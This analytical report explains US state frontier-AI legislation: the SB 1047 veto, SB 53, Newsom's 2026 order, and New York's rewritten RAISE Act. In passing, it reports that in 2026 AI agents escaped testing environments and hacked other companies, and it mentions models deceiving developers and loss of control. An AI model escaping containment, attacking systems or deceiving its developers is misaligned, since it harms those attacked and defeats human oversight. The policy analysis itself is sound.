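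The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz ran the loudest campaign against the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and several Stanford professors also opposed it. So did two prominent Bay Area Democrats in Congress, Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, although Democrats in the state legislature had written and passed it.

Three of the largest companies fought the bill. This is strong evidence against the warning from some opponents that the largest companies secretly wanted it in order to burden smaller rivals.

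Supporters said the bill required little. Wiener said it codified commitments that the biggest AI companies had already made voluntarily, and that it mattered because nobody can enforce a voluntary commitment. If so, the cost of complying would probably have been modest, at least for the protocols and testing.

The opponents' best argument starts with the bill's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Developers would have had to judge that risk while testing methods were still immature, and a mistake could have cost them tens of millions of dollars. A cautious company might have delayed a useful model or refused to publish its weights, and the public would have lost out whether or not the danger was real. CalChamber (2024) argued that the bill would have stifled innovation and endangered California's place as the industry's global hub.

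Lofgren told KQED that rules on AI risk should rest on empirical data and that Congress should write them. The second point had some merit, because a law binding companies in California would in effect have set national policy. Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, described the bill as a de facto national standard in the absence of federal law. But Congress was not writing such a law, which weakened Lofgren's argument. KQED noted that nothing of similar scope had made it out of any congressional committee.

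Dean Ball, a policy analyst who opposed the bill, made a more constructive criticism. He suggested splitting the bill up and working separately on audits, whistleblower protection and transparency. SB 1047 combined shutdown rules, liability, audits, duties for cloud companies and a public computing cluster, so every critic could find something to oppose. California's next steps were close to what Ball suggested.

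### What Newsom wrote

Newsom (2024) opened his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He then made three objections. First, the bill classified models by the cost and amount of computation used to build them, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous. Second, it applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large model, regardless of how people used it. Third, it was not based on "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI capabilities.

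The first two objections seem to contradict each other, because one implies that the bill should have covered small models and the other that it should have exempted large models doing trivial jobs. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that the governor thought the bill both went too far and did not go far enough. Astral Codex Ten blogger Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, doubted that anyone had ever wanted to reject SB 1047 for failing to regulate small models.

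The two objections are consistent if Newsom wanted the law to regulate uses. A small model that decides who gets a loan or helps run a power station would then face strict rules, while a large one that drafts birthday invitations would face none. This position is coherent, and Colorado took the same approach to AI in hiring and lending. But it deals badly with the harms that SB 1047 was meant to prevent. Alexander's example is a terrorist group that fine-tunes a company's published model for an attack. A rule for high-risk uses would put the duty on the terrorists, who will not comply. To prevent that harm, the law has to put some duty on the company that trained the model.

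The demand for evidence is harder to dismiss. Nobody could show that models above the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations were dangerous, because probably no such model was in use yet. The threshold was a drafter's estimate, though the bill required the Government Operations Agency to issue regulations updating the definition by 2027 and every year after that. Wiener said that leading AI researchers had helped write the bill and that it was absurd to suggest it had no empirical basis. The bill did draw on expertise, but the experts were forecasting, and a governor could reasonably want more than a forecast before imposing penalties on this scale.

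Newsom nonetheless distanced himself from people who wanted no law. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face severe, enforceable consequences. He explicitly rejected the view that California had no role in national security risks, and he said a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

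Newsom's veto message did not mention the audits, the shutdown requirement or the size of the penalties, although these imposed the largest burdens on developers. A legislator who took the message at face value would have written a new bill that also covered small models, or one whose requirements depended on how a model was used. Newsom later signed SB 53, which does neither.

### Other explanations for the veto

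Some evidence that Newsom vetoed SB 1047 for the reasons he gave comes from before the veto. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that he voiced doubts about the bill earlier that month at Dreamforce, a technology conference in San Francisco. He also signed 17 other AI bills that year, most of them about specific problems such as deepfakes, which fits his stated preference for regulating uses of AI. His spokesperson told CalMatters that he decides solely on the merits of each bill, but this is weaker evidence because any governor's spokesperson would say the same.

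The main evidence that the threshold was not the real obstacle is Newsom's silence during the session. Wiener told KQED that the governor's office did not engage with his own as the bill moved through the legislature. In August, Wiener was already rewriting large parts of the bill to satisfy its critics, and a request from the governor would have carried more weight than any other. Newsom may not have made up his mind. But if the threshold had been his main objection, he could easily have asked for a different one.

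The second explanation is industry lobbying. Brice described an intense campaign by technology companies to defeat the bill. Alexander, relying on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters, singled out the investor Ron Conway, one of Newsom's closest allies. When Newsom faced a recall election in 2021, Conway helped organize the technology industry against the recall and gave $200,000 to that effort. Alexander also listed the investors Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan among the bill's influential opponents. Alexander's sources had just lost the fight and had reason to blame money, but the donations and the opposition are on record.

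Immergut's work on doctors suggests why such a campaign could fail in the legislature and still succeed. The companies could not persuade 41 Assembly members to withhold support from the bill, but then they needed to persuade only Governor Newsom. However, KQED reported that industry insiders lobbied his office heavily both for and against the bill, along with Hollywood celebrities and members of Congress. The veto would also have followed if Newsom had disliked the bill from the start.

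Kousser's account to KQED combines the two explanations. Few people in Sacramento could predict what the bill would do to the industry, and with many in the industry warning of a chilling effect, officials may have decided it was safer to err on the side of a veto. On this view, lobbying worked by changing what Newsom believed, so his reasons could be sincere even though interested parties had supplied them.

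The third possible reason is pressure from Democrats in Washington. Pelosi publicly opposed the bill and thanked Newsom after the veto. In her statement against it, she relied on the views of Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whom Newsom named as one of his AI advisers the day he vetoed the bill. Supporters of the bill pointed out that Li had founded a startup with money from Andreessen Horowitz. This shows that Pelosi and Newsom trusted some of the same people, but not that she changed his mind, and neither has described a conversation in which she did.

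Newsom's veto message is some evidence against the explanation that he was deferring to his party's members of Congress. He could easily have justified the veto by saying that AI safety is a job for Congress, but he explicitly rejected that argument. He accepted Lofgren's demand for empirical evidence but not her preference for federal rules, which suggests that he was choosing among his allies' arguments rather than following instructions.

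The last explanation is that Newsom was thinking about running for president. KQED reported speculation that he might not want to make enemies among people profiting from AI. This is plausible, but ambition could explain either decision, since he could have vetoed the bill to please donors or signed it to please voters. Alexander cites a poll, with wording agreed on by supporters and opponents, in which Californians favored the bill by 62 to 25 percent. The Democrats also already had Kamala Harris as their presidential nominee in September 2024, so any campaign of his own was years away.

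Judging by the evidence, the governor probably vetoed SB 1047 because he thought it burdened developers too heavily, a view his donors and allies encouraged. His complaint about small models seems to have been his least important reason. National ambition may have played some part, but the record can be explained without it.

Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 suggests that he objected to SB 1047's burden on developers rather than its size threshold. SB 53 kept the same threshold, but Wiener had removed the heaviest duties and made the penalties much smaller. If the threshold had been Newsom's real objection, he should have refused SB 53 too. His signature cannot show whether he reached his view himself or got it from the companies, because he would be expected to sign in either case. Staff analyses and meeting calendars from September 2024 might settle that, as would his decision on a later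 bill that his own advisers recommended and the large developers opposed.

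## Why did the same governor sign SB 53 a year later?

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Scott Wiener wrote both bills, and Democrats controlled the legislature both times. The evidence from 2025 suggests that Newsom signed because the bill had changed enough to satisfy him, rather than because he had changed his mind about what a frontier AI law should do. He did change his mind, but the clearest signs date from 2026, when he asked officials how to bring in a shutdown requirement like the one in SB 1047.

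### The working group

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked three experts to advise him on guardrails for AI. They were Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist whose views Pelosi had cited; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. The group circulated a draft report in March 2025 and finished it in June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill and set out eight principles for lawmakers.

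Newsom had complained that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis, so it mattered what the group counted as evidence. Its members argued that lawmakers should use forecasts, simulations and comparisons with other industries, as well as evidence of past harms. They wrote that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage. Wiener had made a similar argument for SB 1047, relying on expert forecasts.

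The group's advice was more cautious than SB 1047. It recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that the law protect whistleblowers and outside evaluators, and that someone collect reports of harm after a model's release. The group called this approach "trust but verify". As one example, it cited the tobacco industry, where the suppression of independent research left consumers less able to choose and led to years of expensive lawsuits.

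The group also noted that, since the veto, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them, and Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks. By mid-2025, the companies were reporting abilities that supporters of SB 1047 could only predict in 2024.

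One of the group's findings supported Newsom's complaint about size thresholds. The Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach a given level of performance with less computing power than before, so a law that relies on training compute would miss a growing number of capable models over time. The group called thresholds imperfect but necessary and advised lawmakers to make them easy to update.

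Wiener added transparency duties to SB 53 in July, about three weeks after the report came out. California Assembly staff wrote that the bill sought to implement the report's recommendations and took a "very light-touch approach". Its provisions on published frameworks, incident reports, whistleblowers and a yearly review of definitions match the group's principles. The bill followed the group less closely on verification, since developers have to describe any role that outside evaluators played but do not have to use any.

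### What Wiener dropped, softened and kept

The Future of Privacy Forum, in *California’s SB 53*, described the law as a pared-down successor to SB 1047.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10^26 operations |
| Who bears the main duties | Any developer of a covered model | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
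| Release of risky models | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
| Shutdown | Developers must build it in before training | No requirement |
| Safety document | Protocol before training, with a redacted public copy | Public framework, plus a report with each new model |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
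| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training compute, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |
| Cloud companies | Must check on customers who may be training a covered model | No duties |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Public computing cluster (CalCompute) | Planning begins | Planning begins, with a framework due by January 2027 |

Maximum penalties fell most for the models that were most expensive to train. For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, the maximum for a first violation fell from $50 million to $1 million.

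SB 53 did add some duties. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. Large developers must also assess the risks of models they use only in-house. No major developer was publishing such assessments in July 2025, according to *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025).

Keeping the CalCompute cluster in the bill helped hold Wiener's coalition together. Economic Security California Action, which had backed SB 1047 because of the cluster, also sponsored SB 53, as did the youth group Encode. The third sponsor listed in the California Legislature's floor analysis was the Secure AI Project, which replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

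### The votes and the companies

SB 53 met little resistance in committee. A Senate committee passed it 13–0, according to FastDemocracy, and the Assembly's privacy committee passed it 10–0. It then won 59 votes on the Assembly floor, compared with 48 for SB 1047.

The Senate's final vote on SB 53 was 29 to 8 (California Senate, *Senate Daily Summary*, 2025), close to its 30 to 9 vote on SB 1047 the year before. Wiener gained eleven votes in the Assembly with the much milder SB 53, but none in the Senate. The legislature had been willing to pass either bill, so the reason only one became law has to lie with the governor.

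The companies changed their positions more than the senators did. Anthropic had given SB 1047 lukewarm support, but it endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, five days before the final vote. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, did not endorse SB 53. It wrote to Newsom in August asking California to treat developers as compliant if they had already signed up to European or federal safety commitments. The final law partly grants this request by letting the state accept compliance with a comparable federal rule in place of its own incident reporting. Meta had also opposed SB 1047, but it called SB 53 a positive step after the signing. The trade groups changed their positions least, and both the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress lobbied against SB 53.

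Developers had less to lose from SB 53 because they were already doing much of what it required. Phillips-Robins and Singer point out that the leading companies voluntarily published safety policies and reports on new models, although the contents varied and nothing obliged them to continue. In terms of veto-player theory, SB 53 was a small change from the status quo in practice.

### Did the bill move, or did the governor?

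The simplest explanation is that Wiener made the bill less strict, so that Newsom would accept it. On the 0-to-10 strictness scale from the earlier example, SB 1047 was above the governor's limit and SB 53 was well below it.

The working group also made that limit easier to find. In 2024 Wiener had to guess what Newsom would sign, because the governor's office did not engage with Wiener's. A year later he knew much more, because he had a report from experts Newsom had chosen. Bargaining models predict fewer vetoes when legislators know more about what the governor wants.

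However, Wiener made his big concessions on audits, shutdown and penalties, and conceded almost nothing on the veto message's complaints about small models and how people use AI. The theory predicts that a vetoed bill will return with concessions to the governor, so it fits this case only if Newsom's real objection was to the burden on developers.

The other explanation is that Newsom himself had become more willing to regulate. Two events in the summer of 2025 might have persuaded him. The US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, and his own experts reported that the evidence of risk was growing. When he signed SB 53, he said that California's policies mattered beyond its borders "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework".

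That remark was hardly a change of position, since he had already written in his veto message that a California-only law might be warranted if Congress did nothing. The new evidence doesn't explain the signing well either, because it should have made him more willing to sign a strict bill, and SB 53 was a weak one. He might well have signed SB 53 in 2024, when he was already writing that developers must adopt safety protocols. The legislature did not send him a strict bill in 2025, so there was no test of whether his position had changed.

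Newsom presented SB 53 as good for business. His office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), says the law will spur innovation as well as build public trust.

### Was the bill emptied by lobbying?

Critics thought the law conceded too much. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying had weakened it. The California Assembly's September staff analysis (2025) supports part of this account, stating that legislators changed the bill "to address opposition concerns".

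Legislators removed or weakened several protections over the summer. The July version would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, but the final law only lets the Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature. The July version also protected contractors who reported dangers, according to the California Assembly (2025), while the final law covers only certain employees. Developers would have had to publish their assessments of the risks from using their models in-house. They now send them to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the public cannot get them through a records request, according to the law firm Sidley's copy of the bill. Legislators added an audit requirement during the summer and removed it in September.

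SB 53 already lacked the ban on risky releases and the new liability for developers in early July. Wiener had left them out from the start, so lobbying against the bill cannot explain their absence. Critics could fairly answer that he omitted them because lobbying had helped to kill SB 1047, and that he was weakening his own bill before companies asked him to.

Supporters had a principled reason to prefer disclosure. Bommasani and colleagues called the evidence on the gravest risks inconclusive and wanted policies that would produce more. Under SB 53, the state collects incident reports and risk assessments, which legislators can use to decide whether stricter rules are worth their cost. This approach works only if the reports reveal a problem before it causes great harm.

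SB 53's first year exposed a gap in its disclosure rules. In 2026, AI agents from leading developers escaped from testing environments and hacked other companies. The law counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone, so many of these attacks probably fell outside the main reporting duty. In an order that September, Newsom asked officials to widen the definition to cover such attacks. The law's supporters may have been right to start with disclosure, but they made the reporting duty too narrow.

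### The order of September 2026

Newsom issued the order on 18 September 2026, amid public alarm over the hacking incidents. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the open internet and attacked websites and companies. That month, a researcher had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone, and several industry leaders had backed a call for a slowdown by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

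Headlines described the order as telling agencies to draft safety rules, but it did less than that. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) directs the Government Operations Agency to recommend changes to state law by 16 November, in consultation with national experts. The agency had to consider four:

- placing independent verification organizations, private bodies that assess AI systems for risk, inside the labs of large frontier developers
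- having such organizations check the safety frameworks and risk assessments that developers file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models and testing regularly that it works
- making developers report a wider range of incidents in which they lose control of a model

The order also set deadlines for two laws Newsom had signed earlier that month. SB 813 creates a system for certifying verification organizations, and AB 1405 sets up a registry of AI auditors. The order does not require companies to do anything, and CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) explains that it does not yet require a shutoff.

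Even so, Newsom was now asking for versions of two things he had vetoed: a shutdown requirement and outside checks on developers. This does not contradict his veto message, which objected to neither. It also fits his 2024 demand for empirical evidence, since the hacking incidents had actually happened, while Wiener had offered only forecasts.

The order did less to address his other two objections. Its audit proposal applies to large frontier developers, which are defined by training compute and revenue, and nothing in the order makes their duties depend on how people use a model. Since Newsom objected in 2024 that size was the wrong test, he should have asked for a different one. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, accused him of a similar inconsistency over his March 2026 order on the state's AI purchases. Its paper *California's AI Contradiction* argues that the March order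 imposed strict standards without the analysis he had demanded of Wiener.

Newsom's politics may also have changed. In 2024 most of the industry opposed SB 1047, but by September 2026 some of its leaders were asking for regulation, so he had fewer allies to offend. He is widely expected to run for president, as Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) notes, and he promoted the plan on a visit to Washington. The order also required little of him, because its deadlines for the two new laws fall in May and December 2027, when another governor will be in office. Signing SB 813 and AB 1405 is better evidence that his position had changed, because those laws are binding. But the incidents, the industry's shift and the approach of a presidential campaign all came at about the same time, so it is not possible to say how much each mattered.

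### Recommendations stricter than the vetoed bill

Four experts advised the agency: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, who had reviewed a draft of the 2025 report; Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study; and Rob Reich of Stanford. The agency's report came out on 18 November 2026. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes its main proposals. The state would set baseline safety standards itself, and developers would undergo independent testing throughout a model's life. Officials could order an emergency shutdown or cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor.

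These proposals are stricter than SB 1047 on several points. That bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, and the new proposal would also let officials order a shutdown if a company refused to act. The report also suggests a 48-hour deadline for reporting incidents, a day shorter than SB 1047's.

The report also addresses a weakness in SB 1047, which would have had developers arrange and pay for their own audits. Rif Saurous of the nonprofit evaluator METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. The report suggests that state officials could assign auditors to companies. Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, who had co-led Newsom's first working group, welcomed the report's attention to independent evaluation.

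### The next governor

Xavier Becerra, a Democrat, will succeed Newsom as governor in January 2027. In September, neither Becerra nor his Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, would commit to Newsom's AI safety guidelines, according to LAist's *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026).

Becerra was much more definite after he won. In a statement reproduced in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), he called the November report "a starting point that I will build on". He said California had the country's first frontier AI safety law but not yet its strongest, and he promised to work quickly with the legislature on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority. He also said companies should not be allowed to "grade their own safety", which SB 53 largely lets them do.

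On 1 December, Newsom said he would issue another order the following week so that agencies could prepare for new AI laws before the legislature passed them. He said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the November report (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). He did not name them, but Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development, and Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed mandatory safety evaluations. Newsom would like a special session, which would let the bills take effect immediately. The new legislature meets on 7 December, so Becerra is more likely than Newsom to call it.

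Legislators now know much more about what the next governor says he will sign than Wiener knew about Newsom's position in 2024. But Becerra made his promises before any of these bills reached him, and the companies can still lobby over the details. His statement leaves open who would pay the verifiers and who would choose them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, noted that the November report leaves both questions to the legislature.

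## How did New York's governor rewrite the RAISE Act without vetoing it?

In December 2025, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act after legislators promised to repeal its text and replace it, largely with wording from California's SB 53. New York's customs for handling bills after they pass let her get this milder version in less than two weeks. When Newsom, also a Democrat, disliked a frontier AI bill in California, he could only veto it and wait a year for a milder one.

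### A second negotiation in December

New York's legislature rushes to pass hundreds of bills before its session ends in June. The state constitution limits how long the governor can consider a bill after receiving it, but sets no deadline for delivering it. According to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025), legislators traditionally hold bills until the governor asks for them. For example, they passed a ban on non-compete agreements in June 2023, and Hochul waited until 22 December to request and veto it.

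In *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them*, an investigation for the news site New York Focus, Bragg and Mellins (2024) reported that Hochul's office has asked for sensitive bills in December, when the holidays distract the public. State Senator Brad Hoylman-Sigal told them that most of his colleagues consider a bill probably dead if its terms aren't settled by Christmas.

The deal takes the form of a chapter amendment. Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* (2023), a guide by a government reform group, gives a hypothetical example. The legislature cuts the limit on donations to candidates for governor from $18,000 to $2,000. The governor dislikes the bill but fears bad press from a veto, so she signs it in return for a promise that legislators will soon pass a second bill setting the limit at $12,000. Until she signs that second bill,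 the limit is $2,000.

The governor, the Assembly and the Senate all have to agree, and they negotiate in private. As far as Reinvent Albany knows, the promise has no legal force, so once the governor signs, legislators could drop the second bill and keep the version they wanted. But the group knew of no chapter amendment that anyone had stopped. Legislators who broke such a promise would have to deal with the same governor over the next year's bills and the state budget, so they would gain little by breaking it once.

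Bragg and Mellins found that Hochul had amended roughly one in seven of the bills sent to her, twice the rate of her predecessor, Andrew Cuomo, and vetoed about one in eight. For 2025, New York Focus' *Here's Every Bill That Kathy Hochul Vetoed in 2025* (2025) counted 140 vetoes among 856 bills, and 228 bills that she vetoed or amended. That leaves 88 bills that she amended without vetoing, about one in ten. Some of these amendments only fix drafting errors, so the count overstates how often she changes policy.

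A veto lets a governor block a law that is stricter than she will tolerate. A chapter amendment also lets her propose the law she would like, which makes her an agenda setter. Her threat to veto is credible because New York's legislators don't override vetoes. By early 2024, Democrats had held veto-proof majorities for three legislative sessions without overriding a veto, according to Bragg and Mellins. Richard Gottfried, who served in the Assembly for 52 years, called an override the nuclear option and said governors have "bigger bombs". In 2025, Hochul vetoed sixty-odd bills that had passed unanimously.

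Sponsors also have reasons to accept, since they can tell voters that their bill became law and news coverage rarely mentions the amendment. But they sometimes refuse. Hochul twice proposed sweeping changes to the Grieving Families Act, which would widen what relatives can claim in wrongful-death suits. The legislature rejected her changes, and she vetoed the bill both times.

### What legislators passed in June

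Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act. Bores, a Democrat, had worked for the data company Palantir and then for startups. When he introduced the bill, he said developers should have a safety plan, have a third party review it, disclose major incidents, and not fire employees who flag risks.

Legislators dropped the RAISE Act's yearly independent audit and its whistleblower protections before they voted. Both were in the New York State Senate's print of 3 June 2025 but not in the next print, on 9 June. MultiState reported that the audits had raised concerns about cost and effectiveness, and Bores's office believed that state labor law already covered most of the whistleblower section. Both chambers passed the bill on 12 June, according to Plural Policy's *S 6953* (2025), so the bill Hochul received had no audit requirement for her to remove.

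The remaining text was still stricter than SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) applied to any company that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train such models. These companies had to publish a safety protocol, put appropriate safeguards in place, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

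The bill banned developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have done. "Deploy" included a company's own use of a model for anything other than developing it, evaluating models or complying with the law, so a developer could not have escaped the ban by using a dangerous model only in-house.

### The governor's replacement

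Hochul asked the legislature to send her the bill on 8 December, almost six months after it passed, which gave her until 19 December to decide, according to City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025). City & State had seen her draft chapter amendment, which crossed out the entire bill and replaced it with nearly verbatim text from SB 53. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported the same from its own sources.

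Hochul's draft replaced the $100 million compute test with the $500 million revenue test from California's SB 53 and removed the ban on risky releases. It also capped fines at $1 million, down from the legislature's $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that. One source told Issie Lapowsky, who reported on the draft for the news site Transformer, that the message was "Take it or leave it." Legislative leaders would not accept a straight copy of California's law, and City & State's sources thought a veto was likely if Hochul insisted on one.

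Hochul made small concessions to legislators. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), they got back their 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which her draft had extended to 15 days. Developers would have to report once they reasonably believed an incident had occurred. Safety plans would have to describe "in detail" how a company handles risks, not just how it approaches them, as in the draft. Legislators also won a new state office to oversee the law. The maximum fine for repeat violations rose from $1 million in her draft to $3 million, compared with the $30 million legislators had wanted.

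Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December with a memo about the agreed changes. Gounardes introduced the amendment on 8 January 2026. The Senate passed it on 28 January and the Assembly on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The amended text takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The June text was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which was 19 March. Going by those dates, this stricter version, including its ban on risky releases, was in force for eight days before Hochul signed its replacement.

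### What changed

| Provision | Draft of 3 June 2025 | Passed on 12 June 2025 | Final text, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Every year | No requirement | No requirement |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | No provision | No provision |
| Who bears the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on training compute | Same | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
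| Models distilled from a frontier model | Covered | Covered above $5 million in compute | No separate coverage |
| Release of risky models | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Same | No ban |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger |
| Who receives the reports | Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services | The same division and the attorney general | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
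| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | Same | $1 million, then $3 million |
| State power to write further rules | None | None | Yes, for the new office |
| Start | 90 days after becoming law | Same | 1 January 2027 |

The attorney general can sue for penalties under all three versions. The final version also lets the new office fine a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement, which the developer must renew every two years. Large developers pay the office's running costs in proportion to their share.

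The final text kept the 72-hour deadline, but this matters less than it seems because the text defines an incident much more narrowly. The June bill covered the theft of model weights, the failure of important controls and autonomous behavior that no user had asked for, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The final text covers stolen weights or a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured (New York State Senate, 2026). It doesn't require death or injury when a model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Developers must report faster in New York than in California, but they report much the same events.

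The revenue test matters most for companies that train powerful models before they sell much. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a startup led by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, which the June bill would probably have covered. Under the final text, such a company still has to publish a short report on any frontier model it trains and disclose incidents. But the section on civil penalties names only large frontier developers, so it is unclear what the state could do if a smaller one ignored these duties.

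One of Lapowsky's sources said that Hochul had let China off the hook by dropping distilled models, which are smaller models trained on the output of a larger one. OpenAI has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing this with ChatGPT. But the June bill would have covered fewer developers of distilled models than this complaint suggests. A company that distilled a model for $6 million would have trained a "frontier model" under the bill, but it would have had no obligations until its total spending on such models passed $100 million.

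### Lobbying and campaign money

Technology groups tried to stop or weaken the bill in the second half of 2025. NetChoice and Chamber of Progress, two trade associations, asked Hochul for a veto. The American Innovators Network, backed by Andreessen Horowitz, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in the state that year and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising, according to Transformer. Almost $60,000 of that went to Google ads against the RAISE Act, and those ads appeared more than six million times. Some of the network's spending targeted other AI bills. The American Prospect reported that the network also sent New Yorkers text messages urging them to oppose the RAISE Act.

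Labor groups, some startups and investors, and Geoffrey Hinton backed the bill. Transformer cited polling in which 84 percent of New Yorkers supported it, though probably few of them knew what was in it. Supporters also gave money to Hochul's campaign for reelection in 2026, and a fundraiser Bores held for her raised $250,000.

Bores was running for Congress in 2026, for the Manhattan seat of the Democrat Jerry Nadler. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates), attacked him over the RAISE Act. Its funders included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Fox News reported that Bores described himself as the target of a $100 million campaign. According to City & State, the super PAC pledged that sum against candidates who favor regulation, of whom Bores was one, so his description overstates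 what the group set aside for him.

The first attack ad came out the week Hochul sent for the bill, many months before the primary. Lapowsky suggested that the super PAC behind it may have been trying to influence the governor as well as voters, and one of her sources thought the group had scared Hochul. The American Prospect's sources suggested that Hochul let the bill linger to extract as much as possible from both sides.

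These sources were all anonymous, and those who had read her draft disliked it. Hochul's spokesperson said donations have no impact on government decisions. The best evidence against simple industry capture is that, by Lapowsky's account, Hochul's draft went further than New York's own technology lobby had asked. Tech:NYC had told legislators that it preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to SB 53's. Copying a law that another Democratic governor had already signed was also the least risky choice for Hochul. The donations may have made her more cautious, but caution would have led her to California's text anyway.

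### Veto, compromise or agenda-setting?

Hochul used the threat of a veto to set the agenda. She wrote the draft both sides then worked from, and most of what legislators won back was an adjustment to it. This fits the prediction that a governor who can propose wording will bargain instead of vetoing, and that the law will end up closer to her ideal than the bill the legislature first passed. Hochul gained because she proposed the text, not because the number of veto players changed, since both chambers still had to pass the amendment.

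The theory also helps to explain why Hochul didn't get everything. SB 53 already bound the same large companies before the bargaining began, so they would have faced its rules even if she had vetoed the RAISE Act. A New York copy of SB 53 would have added little except a right for New York's attorney general to sue. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between "signing this bill and a veto". The sponsors would therefore have lost little by refusing a copy, and Hochul had to add something that California's law lacked.

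It is harder to explain why the governor negotiated instead of vetoing the bill. If her ideal law was a copy of SB 53, which the companies had to follow anyway, she should have preferred a veto to anything stricter. Perhaps she wanted a law slightly stricter than California's, and her draft was an opening bid. More likely, she also wanted a law to sign. On the day of the deal she wrote on X that New York was "setting the national standard" while the federal government did nothing. The sponsors wanted a law with their names on it too. Both sides could claim credit for passing something, which probably made agreement easier, but a model that measures only strictness leaves this out.

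### Gutted, or made workable?

Critics say Hochul removed the parts of the bill that could have stopped a company from doing something dangerous. Under the final text, a developer can still release a model that fails the developer's own safety tests, provided the developer discloses its assessment and follows its published framework. Bores blamed pressure from Big Tech. A wider objection was that SB 53's supporters had meant it as a minimum, and a second large state adopting the same text could make it the maximum, which some in the industry wanted.

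Hochul's stated reason was that the June bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The criticism was fair, because the bill required "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risk and defined neither word. Ranjit Singh of the think tank Data & Society told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general read "reasonable". But Hochul could have addressed the vagueness by proposing a test for unreasonable risk, and her draft deleted the ban instead.

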